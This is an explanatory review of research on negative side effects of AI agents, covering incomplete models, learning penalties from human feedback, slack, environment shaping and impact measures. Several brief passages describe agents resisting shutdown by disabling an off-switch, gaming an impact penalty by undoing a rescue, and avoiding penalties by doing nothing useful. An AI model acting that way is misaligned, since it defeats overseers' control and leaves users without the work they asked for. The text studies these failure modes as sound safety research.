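# Negative side effects as a product of incomplete knowledge in AI systems

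## The thesis that side effects come from incomplete knowledge

In research on artificial intelligence, a negative side effect is an undesired effect of a system's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones, as when a robot vacuum cleaner cleans the floor but chips the paint off the doors. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar surveyed the subject in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* and proposed that side effects in general occur because the system acts on a model that leaves out parts of the world. Their plainest example is a self-driving car whose designers tested it carefully for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. On a wet street, the car does not slow down for puddles and splashes people walking nearby. Its model accounts for travel time but not for splashing pedestrians, so driving fast through puddles is the best action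 under that model.

Saisubramanian and colleagues posted the survey as a preprint in August 2020 and last revised it in October 2021. The final version appeared in *AI Magazine*, volume 42, issue 4, which the journal's citation dates to 2022. They compared seven methods for reducing side effects in the first preprint and ten in the printed article.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already listed side effects among five research problems about accidents in machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for knocking it over, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Amodei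 and colleagues attributed the problem to the objective, which rewards one aspect of a large environment and in effect gives no weight to the rest. An agent may then cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. They also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, because the surroundings may already reflect what people want.

The survey addresses the same problem but moves the emphasis from the objective to knowledge. It also adds distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, to the causes of side effects. Amodei and colleagues had treated it as a separate problem.

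### How a robot comes to dirty a rug

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions to achieve an assigned task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the example of a robot that must push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible, across a floor partly covered by a rug.

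The robot plans with a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes a situation: where the robot is, whether it is pushing the box, what kind of surface lies under it. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each of the others. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and here every action simply costs one unit of time. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The value of following a policy π from a state s is

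V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

where R is the reward, T is the probability of reaching the next state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot looks for the policy with the highest value. If the quickest route crosses the rug, the best policy crosses the rug, and a better planner will only find that route more reliably.

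The same paper simulates the puddle example on a grid of streets. Each move has a cost of 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed, so a car whose model includes only these costs drives through every puddle at high speed. The penalty for a splash is 5, or 10 when a pedestrian is close by. The simulation tracks penalties separately from travel costs, since the time a task takes and the damage it does may have no common unit. The car's states already record puddles and pedestrians, so its model lacks only the penalty. An incomplete model can therefore omit a feature of the world, or include the feature but omit the fact that people care about it.

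### What counts as a side effect

The strength of the survey's thesis depends on how "side effect" is defined. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines it as any change a plan causes in the real world that the goal did not explicitly prescribe, which includes desirable changes. The survey counts only undesired effects. In their 2022 paper on the open world, Saisubramanian and colleagues also required the effect to be "unmodeled", which makes the thesis true by definition. Because the survey's definition does not include that condition, its thesis is a claim about the causes of side effects and could be wrong about some of them.

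The survey focuses on effects that people discover once a system is in use. It excludes system failures and effects that an attacker provokes. It gives less attention to catastrophes, on the grounds that developers generally test for those before release. In the survey's view, a side effect need not mean that the system's objective conflicts with what its user wants.

### Why the knowledge is missing

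Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may have no prior knowledge of its side effects. Designers find these effects hard to foresee. Many systems operate in settings that differ from those used to train and test them. Finally, many side effects violate preferences, which are hard to write down and vary between people and cultures.

Local customs can cause a product to be used in conditions its developers did not test. In South Korea in February 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman who was napping on her floor. Crowe (2015) pointed out in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* that sitting and sleeping on the floor is common there. A team that tested its product in homes where everyone sleeps in a bed could easily have missed the danger.

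Beyond these practical reasons, there is a more general argument that no model can be complete. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, bases it on two old problems. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs a tail pipe with no potato in it. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every consequence of an action, including trivial ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, a person who walks into a room also brings a shirt into it. Dietterich adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because error in machine learning rises with the complexity of the model and falls with the amount of training data. A model of everything would therefore need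 an enormous amount of data.

This establishes that every model omits something, but not that any particular omission was unavoidable. Puddles, for example, are common on roads, so developers could plausibly have anticipated them. According to the survey, developers could catch some side effects before release, but not all of them.

### Seven properties and what they imply for a remedy

The survey classifies side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity, observability and exclusivity, because a remedy that suits one kind of effect can be useless or dangerous for another.

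Side effects range in severity from those people can ignore to failures that endanger lives. When a car fails to detect a construction worker's hand gestures, the failure is dangerous enough that the remedy is to suspend the system, redesign the model and test it again. The authors conjecture that many side effects, including the splashing car, fall in the middle, where they need correcting but don't justify taking the product out of service. They offer no count to support this, but the methods they review aim mostly at that middle range.

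Some damage is reversible. If a robot marks a wall, someone can repaint it even if the robot can't, so cleaning up afterwards may be good enough. Irreversible damage, such as a broken vase, has to be prevented, so the agent must learn about the danger without making the mistake first.

In the 2022 paper, an effect is avoidable if at least one policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it. The survey's example of an unavoidable effect is a car splashing pedestrians when every road to its destination has puddles, though a car that can slow down could presumably still avoid splashing them. When no harmless policy exists, someone has to decide how much delay or lost quality to accept for less damage. That depends on how much the users mind, so designers can't decide it without asking them.

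How often a side effect occurs depends on where the agent works. A box-pushing robot may rarely dirty a rug on average but do so constantly in a home with rugs nearly everywhere. Robot vacuums that run over pet waste and smear it through the house seem to follow this pattern. One owner in Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around* had this happen between five and ten times in two years. An average over all customers would hide such a household, and a correction made for that household might fit better than a change to every machine.

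Stochasticity describes whether a side effect always occurs when the conditions for it are present. If it does, the effect is deterministic. The survey's example of a probabilistic effect is a robot that sometimes slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall in 20 percent of its slips. Probabilistic effects are harder to learn. If the slips are independent, a robot that has slipped five times has about one chance in three of having left no scratch (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and in that case feedback on the five slips would suggest that slipping is harmless.

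Whether an agent can observe a side effect depends on its sensors and on what its states can represent. The paper distinguishes observing an effect from recognising it as unwanted. A robot may accurately register the scratch it has just made on a wall without having any information that people dislike scratches. It then has no reason to avoid making another, and a better camera won't change that. If a person supplies the missing judgement as feedback, the robot only has to detect the conditions that lead to a scratch, so that it can connect the feedback with them. If it has to reach the judgement alone, it needs much broader knowledge of the world. Feedback is still limited by what the robot can detect. For example, a robot that cannot tell rug from tile will not learn to keep off the rug, however often its owner objects.

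Exclusivity, the last property, is whether the side effect stops the agent from finishing its task. Self-driving cars in Boston were programmed not to hit obstacles, so they stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. Developers then programmed the cars to edge forward and startle the birds. A stopped car is easy to notice, but the car that splashes pedestrians still arrives on time, so a test of task performance alone would miss the splashing. Most of the research deals with side effects like this, which do not interfere with the task, and designers need a separate source of information to detect them.

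### The methods the survey compares

The survey sorts the methods for reducing side effects into five families:

- In model and policy update, designers correct the reward function or add a penalty function for side effects, and the agent computes a new policy.
- In constrained optimisation, the agent leaves alone any feature it is unsure about and asks a person before changing one.
- In minimising deviation from a baseline, the agent pays a penalty for moving the world away from a reference state.
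- In human-agent collaboration, people make small changes to the surroundings so that the agent does less damage.
- In methods with auxiliary objectives and future tasks, the agent has an incentive to preserve its ability to achieve other goals later.

In a table, Saisubramanian and colleagues compared ten methods against the classification of side effects. They marked eight as handling deterministic side effects and the other two as indifferent to whether effects are deterministic or probabilistic. None was therefore designed specifically for probabilistic effects, such as a robot scratching the wall in one of every five slips. In their August 2020 preprint, they had written that methods for deterministic effects often extend to probabilistic ones with little or no modification, but the printed article omits that remark. They also marked six of the ten methods as handling effects that the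 agent can observe, which is a somewhat awkward restriction given the thesis that side effects come from what the agent doesn't know.

### A public collection of real cases

Researchers had evaluated these methods on toy problems, often small grids with a few objects. To provide more realistic examples, the survey team set up a public repository of cases from deployed systems and prototypes, now on Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* site. Anyone may report a case, and the team reviews each report before adding it. Simulation has remained in use since then. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper on learning to reduce avoidable and unavoidable side effects, reports tests in four simulated domains.

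The Oregon State University list has seven entries, with incidents from 2015 to 2020. Three concern robot vacuums: the pet waste, the woman's hair and the chipped doors. The others are the Boston seagulls, cars that swerve to find the centre of their lane, an Amazon Alexa that ordered dollhouses after hearing a phrase on television, and Facebook moderation software that wrongly blocked small businesses' advertisements. Saisubramanian or Kamar contributed all seven, although the public was also invited to contribute. The splashing car, the survey's plainest case, is not on the list and is an illustration with no recorded incident behind it.

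Seven cases are enough to show that side effects happen in products people use, and not only in robots. Six entries also record the task's outcome, and in four of those the system completed the task or kept working normally. That fits the authors' view that damage often doesn't interfere with the task, but they chose the cases themselves, so the proportion is weak evidence for it.

A collection of news stories cannot show how common side effects are, because journalists report the alarming and funny cases and nobody counts the cleaning cycles in which nothing goes wrong. Making the collection larger does not solve this problem on its own. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduces the much larger AI Incident Database, acknowledges that researchers lack the means to track incidents across a whole population, and that it is difficult to show how the rate of one type of incident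 changes over time.

The survey and the repository also repeat mistakes from the press. Both call the machine in the South Korean accident a Roomba, but iRobot, which makes the Roomba, told Crowe's publication that the vacuum was not one of its models. The repository entry also describes the machine as "mistaking her hair for dust", which is a claim about its inner workings. In CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack*, the woman describes looking for the power switch while the machine kept running, and firefighters describe how much hair it had sucked in. Their testimony is good evidence of the harm, but someone would have to examine the vacuum's software to find out whether it had any representation of hair or of a person lying on the floor.

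## Learning from people which effects to avoid

If an agent does damage because its model is incomplete, the most direct remedy is for a person who has the missing knowledge to supply it. People can supply knowledge that the agent can't observe, because the severity of damage depends partly on who suffers it. In their 2022 paper on the open world, Saisubramanian and colleagues make the probability of a side effect depend on what the agent does and where, and the penalty depend also on the user's tolerance. Suppose two homes have the same floor plan and the same rug, and a robot pushes the same dirty box along the same path in both. If one owner was about to throw the rug away and the other inherited it from a grandmother, the damage matters much more to the second owner. The robot can't learn this by inspecting the rugs, so someone has to tell it.

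A designer who fixes the reward function before the agent starts operating in its environment has to foresee everything that could matter there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) recommends updating the reward during operation instead, so that people can comment on what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

### Putting the task first, within limits

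In the 2022 paper's method, the agent first collects feedback about its actions. It then fits a statistical model to the feedback to predict a penalty for actions that nobody has commented on. Finally, it plans again, giving its assigned task (the primary objective) strict priority over reducing the learned penalty. This ordering is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. The framework comes from Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015).

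With a strict order alone, the agent could reduce damage only by choosing among equally good ways of doing the task. The method therefore includes a slack, δ, the largest loss on the primary objective that the user accepts to reduce side effects. It uses a slack instead of adding a weighted penalty to the task reward because weights are hard to tune and may give no guarantee about the task.

In an invented example of how slack works, a robot can push a box to its goal by three routes. The first takes 10 steps and crosses two rug cells, the second takes 12 steps and crosses one, and the third takes 14 steps and avoids the rug. Each rug cell crossed adds a penalty of 10, and steps count equally, without discounting.

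| Slack | Routes within the slack | Robot's choice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 steps | 10 steps | 20 |
| 2 | 10 or 12 steps | 12 steps | 10 |
| 4 | 10, 12 or 14 steps | 14 steps | 0 |

The paper also gives an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. It solves the task normally, which here gives a cost of 10. It then disables every action that has a side effect, solves the task again and gets 14. The difference, 4, is the slack. If no route remains, the algorithm returns infinity, and the user has to choose a slack.

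Because the order is strict, the robot uses all its slack, even for a tiny improvement. If the penalty for each rug cell were 0.1 instead of 10, a robot with a slack of 4 would still walk the four extra steps. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing users the results of several slack values so they can choose.

The planner applies the slack one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the value, for the task alone, of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent may take action a only if

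max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where the maximum runs over all available actions a′ and γ is the discount factor. Each permitted action therefore loses at most (1 − γ)δ. A loss one step later counts γ times as much, a loss two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. The total loss is at most (1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …), and since the sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − γ), the total cannot exceed δ.

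This rule guarantees the limit by spreading the slack over infinitely many future decisions, so it can exclude detours that the total slack would permit. With γ = 0.95, the value in the paper's experiments, a slack of 4 allows a loss of 0.2 per decision. Suppose the three routes in the example separate at the first step and don't meet again before the goal. With discounting, taking the 14-step route instead of the 10-step route loses about 2.2, all of it at the fork. That is within the total slack of 4, but the rule forbids the detour until the slack reaches about 44.

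The program used for the published simulations may have applied the slack more loosely than the printed rule. By the same arithmetic, a car that slows down for a puddle loses one unit in a single move, which the rule permits only with a slack of 20. The computed slacks were typically within 15 percent of the cost of a trip across a small grid, yet more slack did tend to reduce the damage in the driving tests.

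### What different kinds of feedback teach

People can give the feedback in several ways. In one, called approval, the agent picks a situation and an action at random, and a person accepts or rejects the action. A strict person rejects any action that does damage, while a lenient one rejects only those that do severe damage. Approval is easy to give, but a single action is hard to judge without seeing what the agent is trying to do.

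With corrections, a person watches the agent work, stops it before a bad action and names a better one. The agent then treats every other action in that state as unacceptable, which may be wrong if several were harmless. Someone also has to watch the whole time. Demonstrations need less supervision, because the person performs the task only a few times. Wherever the agent's plan differs from the demonstrations, the agent assumes its plan does damage. A person who walks to the left of a table out of habit would therefore teach the agent that going to the right is harmful.

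The agent can also explore by trying random actions and receiving a penalty when one does damage. People then don't have to comment on its actions, but exploring can be dangerous outside a simulator, and a designer still has to program the penalties into the simulator.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these forms on the box-pushing and driving tasks, using five 15×15 grids for each and averaging the results over 100 trials. A program simulated the person. Corrections needed the fewest queries. Strict approval greatly reduced the damage with 500 queries, as did idealised feedback in which the person states the exact penalty for a random action. Lenient approval did worse because it gave no information about mild damage. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but did not always minimise the damage, even with more queries. Exploration also worked after a reasonable number of episodes.

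An adapted version of relative reachability, a method that penalises deviation from a baseline, served as a comparison. With a penalty model learned from random queries, it performed poorly at every query budget, but with a perfect model it sometimes came close to the best possible result. In that test at least, the quality of the knowledge seems to have mattered more than the planning method.

When no route avoided the damage, the slack was set at 15 percent of the task's cost. Strict approval then did worse because it records mild and severe damage the same way, so the robot could not choose the lesser harm.

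These results are encouraging, but the learning problem was very small. The box-pushing robot learned from only two features: whether it was pushing the box, and which of three surfaces lay under it. Five hundred answers is a lot for the six possible combinations, and a real home has many more than two features.

The experiments then left out the features that the task itself did not need. The robot's learner received only whether the robot was pushing the box, and the car's learner received only the car's speed. Both learned less well. A robot that cannot tell rug from tile can at best average its owner's answers about the two. It therefore predicts the same penalty for every push, and the plan with the least predicted damage is the one with the fewest pushes, which may well be the short route across the rug. The car would learn that speed is somewhat bad everywhere and might slow down on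 dry streets too.

More feedback would only make these averages more precise. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) explicitly assumes that side effects correlate with features the agent's states already contain. Feedback can supply a missing penalty, but it cannot add a feature that the agent's model has no way to represent. A robot might use location as a crude substitute and learn to avoid a spot without knowing that a rug lies there, but what it learned would be useless once someone moved the rug.

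### Changing the room instead of the robot

If the robot cannot represent the rug, its owner can roll the rug up. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this kind of change to the surroundings "environment shaping". The agent needs no new features and doesn't have to learn anything about side effects.

In their procedure, the agent plans its task and shows the person some sample routes. The person estimates the damage from these routes and picks the change to the environment that reduces it most, after subtracting the cost of making the change. The agent then plans again. If it can no longer finish the task within its slack, the person undoes the change and tries another. The cycle stops when the damage is tolerable or when no remaining change is worth its cost.

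In the box-pushing test, the robot could dirty a rug or knock over a vase, each with a penalty of 5. A simulated person could choose from 24 changes to the room, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving the vase to a corner. After seeing at most five sample routes, the simulated person found a change that prevented all the damage without lengthening the robot's route. Considering only three sufficiently different changes worked about as well and halved the number of trials. When the robot has no harmless route in the original room, shaping the room can still eliminate the damage, whereas feedback can only reduce it.

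The driving test used a 25×15 grid with potholes, where people could fill the holes or lower the speed limit. With a slack of 25 percent, trying all the changes eliminated the damage after ten sample routes. Trying only four changes reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

Learning from feedback failed in both tests. That comparison is weak evidence about which method is better in general, because the agents' states did not include the rug or the potholes, and the box-pushing robot was allowed no slack.

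The user has to watch the agent, predict its behaviour from a few routes, and have both the skill and the authority to change the surroundings. A homeowner can cover a rug, for example, but a car owner can't fill potholes or set speed limits. The method also starts from a ready-made list of possible changes, so someone must already have thought of options such as the protective sheet. A permanent change can get in the way of other tasks or other robots, a problem that doesn't arise in the study because it covers one agent repeating one task.

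### Whether people will help

Both approaches depend on people being willing to make an effort. Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* describes a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers screened 500 people with a questionnaire, invited 300 to the main surveys and received 183 valid responses about each of two products, a robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes or brakes harshly at stop signs.

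Respondents were willing to tolerate mild to moderate effects, but wanted the system to reduce them as far as possible. They were generally willing to help by giving feedback, marking safe areas or rearranging the surroundings. They also generally accepted a less efficient system, such as one that takes a longer route. They were more positive about this for the car, perhaps because human drivers take detours to avoid bumpy roads. This acceptance of lower efficiency supports the idea of slack, though the 2021 slides give no percentages.

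People who say in a survey that they would supervise a vacuum cleaner every week may not do it, and evidence from chatbots suggests that the gap could be large. Adobe's *better ai requires better human collaboration* cites an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89 percent contained any user feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that users' comments often lacked the detail a system would need to act on them. The comparison isn't exact, since many of those conversations may have needed no correction, and a person with a scratched wall has a stronger reason to complain. Still, a method that needs hundreds of answers from each household is probably impractical.

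### When the task should not come first

The slack limits how much worse the robot can do at its task, but not how much damage it can cause. In the invented example, a robot with a slack of 2 takes the 12-step route and crosses one rug cell. It would do the same if the penalty for crossing that cell were 10,000, because the slack doesn't allow a thirteenth step. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept this limitation and restrict their method to effects that are not safety-critical. They write that for dangerous effects, safety may have to take priority over the task.

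That restriction is reasonable but hard to apply. The method is for agents with no prior knowledge of their side effects, yet someone has to know beforehand that none of those effects will be dangerous. Testing before release can give some assurance, but less in the unfamiliar settings that motivated the method.

Reversing the order, so that avoiding damage comes before the task, also has a drawback. The agent will still do its task if it knows a harmless way, but if every way does some damage, it will do nothing. Dropping the reward for the task altogether is worse. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties for checkable bad actions such as destructive commands, reports that training on a penalty without any reward for the outcome led to zero success in every run, because the agent avoided penalties by doing nothing useful. This is a good reason to keep a reward for the task, but it does not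 show that the task should rank first.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) chose the more cautious order. Their agent has a list of features it isn't sure it may change, and it first looks for a plan that changes none of them. Only if no such plan exists does it ask a person, selecting questions to limit the worst-case regret. In a 2020 extension, the agent also works out whether side effects are unavoidable, and stops if they are. In the invented example, it would take the 14-step route without asking anyone, even if the owner didn't care about the rug. People have to answer few questions under this approach, but the agent protects the rug only if the rug is on its list.

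In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats the reward function the designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than a complete statement of it, and infers the intended reward. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the algorithm does not scale to large, complex settings, and developers would have to test a deployed system extensively after changing its reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method better suited to side effects dangerous enough to justify taking the product out of service.

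### Fewer questions, and more than one robot

Since people's patience is limited, Saisubramanian's group later looked for ways to get more out of each question. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, the robot groups similar situations and asks more often in the groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. To choose the form of each question, it weighs what it has learned from each form so far, how much effort that form takes and how likely the person is to answer.

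The February 2026 version adds a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting the objects in between. The average penalty was 3.83 with the adaptive method, 10.50 when the robot used only demonstrations, and 11.55 when it adapted the form of its questions but chose the situations at random. Choosing which situations to ask about therefore mattered at least as much as choosing the form of the questions. An earlier method, which chooses the form of feedback by estimating how reliably a person answers, had an average penalty of 5.00. The adaptive method's advantage over it is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

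Participants rated the effort of giving approval at 2.11 on a seven-point scale and that of giving demonstrations at 2.62, the only significant difference between forms of feedback. Over whole sessions, they rated the effort of the adaptive method at 2.34 and that of the earlier method at 2.64, but this difference was not significant.

The adaptive method also drops the strict order and adds the task reward and the penalty with equal weights, so nothing limits the loss on the task. In simulations in the 2024 version of *Adaptive Querying*, the average cost of completing one task with unavoidable side effects rose from 36.0 to 63.0. Some users might accept that increase, but a slack would have let them set the limit themselves.

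Feedback becomes harder to use when several robots cause the damage together. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may cause no problem, but several at once block the way for human workers. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) divides the joint penalty among the robots. For each robot, a central program compares the actual penalty with the lowest one that robot could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its shelf. A robot that could have done more to prevent the damage receives a larger share. Each robot then plans again, giving priority to the task and then to reducing its own penalty. The formula is fairly blunt, because a robot that could not have changed the penalty still gets half as much blame as one that could have eliminated the worst possible penalty.

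The central program needs a model of the damage from the start, either from its designers or from human feedback. With this model, the method reduced side effects in simulations with up to 100 robots, even when only half of them changed their plans. In a test with two real robots, the share of harmful states they encountered fell from 40.33 to 10.33 percent on a map where they could not avoid such states entirely. Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented the work at a robotics conference in May 2025.

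## Limiting impact without knowing what people value

Human feedback protects only the things that someone thinks to comment on. Designers can instead use an impact measure, which tracks how much an agent changes the world or what is achievable in it, and penalize the agent in proportion. They then don't have to say beforehand which changes are bad.

The main argument for limiting impact is that designers can describe a task far more easily than they can list everything that should stay the same. If unplanned changes are bad on average, as Amodei and colleagues expected, an agent that avoids unnecessary change should avoid a lot of damage its designers never imagined.

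*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) also argues that correcting a robot's goal doesn't undo the damage it has already done. If a factory robot has the wrong reward function, its designers can replace the function, but that won't repair equipment the robot has broken. The broken equipment makes it harder to produce anything that equipment could have made, including the product the designers wanted. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even with no information about which goal that is.

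People may also agree more readily about impact than about value. Naiff and Goel (2023) remark in *Low-impact agency* that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, though not on whether it was good. They add that a measure can safely err toward overestimating impact, since this mostly just makes the agent less useful.

### Reward minus a penalty for change

Most proposals share a form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use to compare them. In slightly simplified notation, it is

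R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

where s is the current state and R_spec is the reward function the designer specified. The baseline b is the state of the world with which the measure compares the actual one, and d is the size of the deviation between them. The number λ sets how much reward the agent gives up for each unit of deviation. If λ is zero, the agent ignores its impact, and if λ is very large, it does nothing. Saisubramanian's group used a slack partly to avoid tuning a weight like this.

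*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, an obvious choice for d, is too crude a measure. After any irreversible action the agent can't get back at all, so the penalty reaches its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette would then have no reason to avoid breaking anything else in the kitchen.

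### Relative reachability

Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many states the agent can no longer reach. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum runs over all policies. With γ below 1, distant states count as less reachable. With γ equal to 1, the undiscounted case, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there. To compute the penalty, the agent compares the reachability of every state from the baseline and from its current state, ignores any gains, and averages the losses:

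d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states.

An invented example has one robot and one vase. The robot is on the left or the right of a room, and the vase is intact or broken, which gives four states. The robot can move freely and can break the vase from either side, but can't repair it. Suppose the robot breaks the vase, and the baseline is a world with the vase intact.

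| State | Reachability from the baseline | Reachability after the break | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, robot left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vase intact, robot right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vase broken, robot left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken, robot right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average loss is 2/4, so the penalty is 0.5λ. If breaking the vase earns the robot one more point of reward than taking a detour, and the penalty applies once, the detour is the better choice for any λ above 2. Walking across the room adds no penalty, because the robot can always walk back.

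With discounting, reversible actions also incur a penalty. If γ is 0.9 and moving and breaking each take one step, the penalty is 0.475λ for breaking the vase and 0.0475λ for crossing the room, a tenth as much.

### Attainable utility preservation

A drawback of relative reachability is that it compares every pair of states, which is impractical in a large world. Turner and colleagues replaced the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the most auxiliary reward it could collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with the value of doing nothing, written ∅:

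penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent divides the penalty by the total Σ Q_i(s, ∅), so the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter, then subtracts λ times the result from its task reward. In the vase example, breaking the vase would eliminate the value of an auxiliary reward for intact vases but wouldn't change the value of one for standing on the left.

Because the formula takes absolute values, gains in ability count as impact too. This matters when people want to switch the agent off. An agent that disables its off-switch loses no abilities compared with being off, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalise it for disabling the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

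In the gridworld tests, which use small worlds of squares, the results depend heavily on λ. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward afterwards. The penalty then equals the total it is divided by, so finishing the task yields 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

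*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. During its current task, the agent receives extra reward based on what it could do if that task ended and a new one began from the current state. The new task is to reach a random state, and it is worth γⁿ if the agent needs n steps. The extra reward is the average value over possible tasks. In the four-state example, breaking the vase makes half of the possible future tasks worth nothing.

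This reward alone would encourage the agent to meddle. If a person is about to eat some food, future tasks involving that food will soon be impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. The method therefore adds an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline state. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so the task is worth γ raised to the larger of their two step counts. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the second agent can't do the task, and the real agent gets no credit for taking the food.

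In a world without chance events, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline. The two formulas differ only by the value of each task from the baseline, which the agent can't influence.

### The vase on the belt and the open door

All three methods need a baseline, and each of the usual choices fails in some cases. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

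Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with using the starting state as a baseline in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt to prevent it.

An agent with the inaction baseline leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty continues after the rescue. The agent's best plan can be to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back. Undiscounted relative reachability avoids this, since rescuing the vase makes no state unreachable.

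The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo the rescue, because it penalizes each change only once. It causes trouble in a different example, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. To catch such delayed damage, the agent simulates doing nothing after each action. When it opens the door, the simulation predicts a broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty. Once the door is open, however, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase becomes the baseline. Closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. If the measure also penalizes gains, as attainable utility preservation does, saving the vase can even add to the penalty.

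For discounted relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, the three examples come out as follows.

| Baseline | Customer's sushi | Rescued vase | Front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it away | Leaves it safe | Closes it |
| Inaction | Leaves it alone | Puts it back on the belt | Closes it |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Leaves it safe | Leaves it open |

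In 2018 Krakovna's group favoured the stepwise baseline, but by 2020 it recommended a baseline of inaction from the start. To stop the agent from putting the vase back, it suggested rewarding every state in which the vase is safe, not only the moment of rescue. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. A continuing reward also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and if it is large enough, the agent may ignore side effects after the task is done. Lindner's group would prefer a baseline that lets the agent undo steps it took along the way, such as opening the door, but not the results the task was meant to achieve. This requires a causal model of which results belong to the task.

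### Tests in small worlds

In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues scored each agent from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the desired one, averaged over 20 runs. In one world the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. Agents with no penalty, or with a penalty for being unable to return to the baseline, scored 0. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility preservation scored close to 1.

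These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods work. For each penalty in each world, the experimenters picked the λ that did best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who doesn't know which side effects to look for has no such measure for choosing λ.

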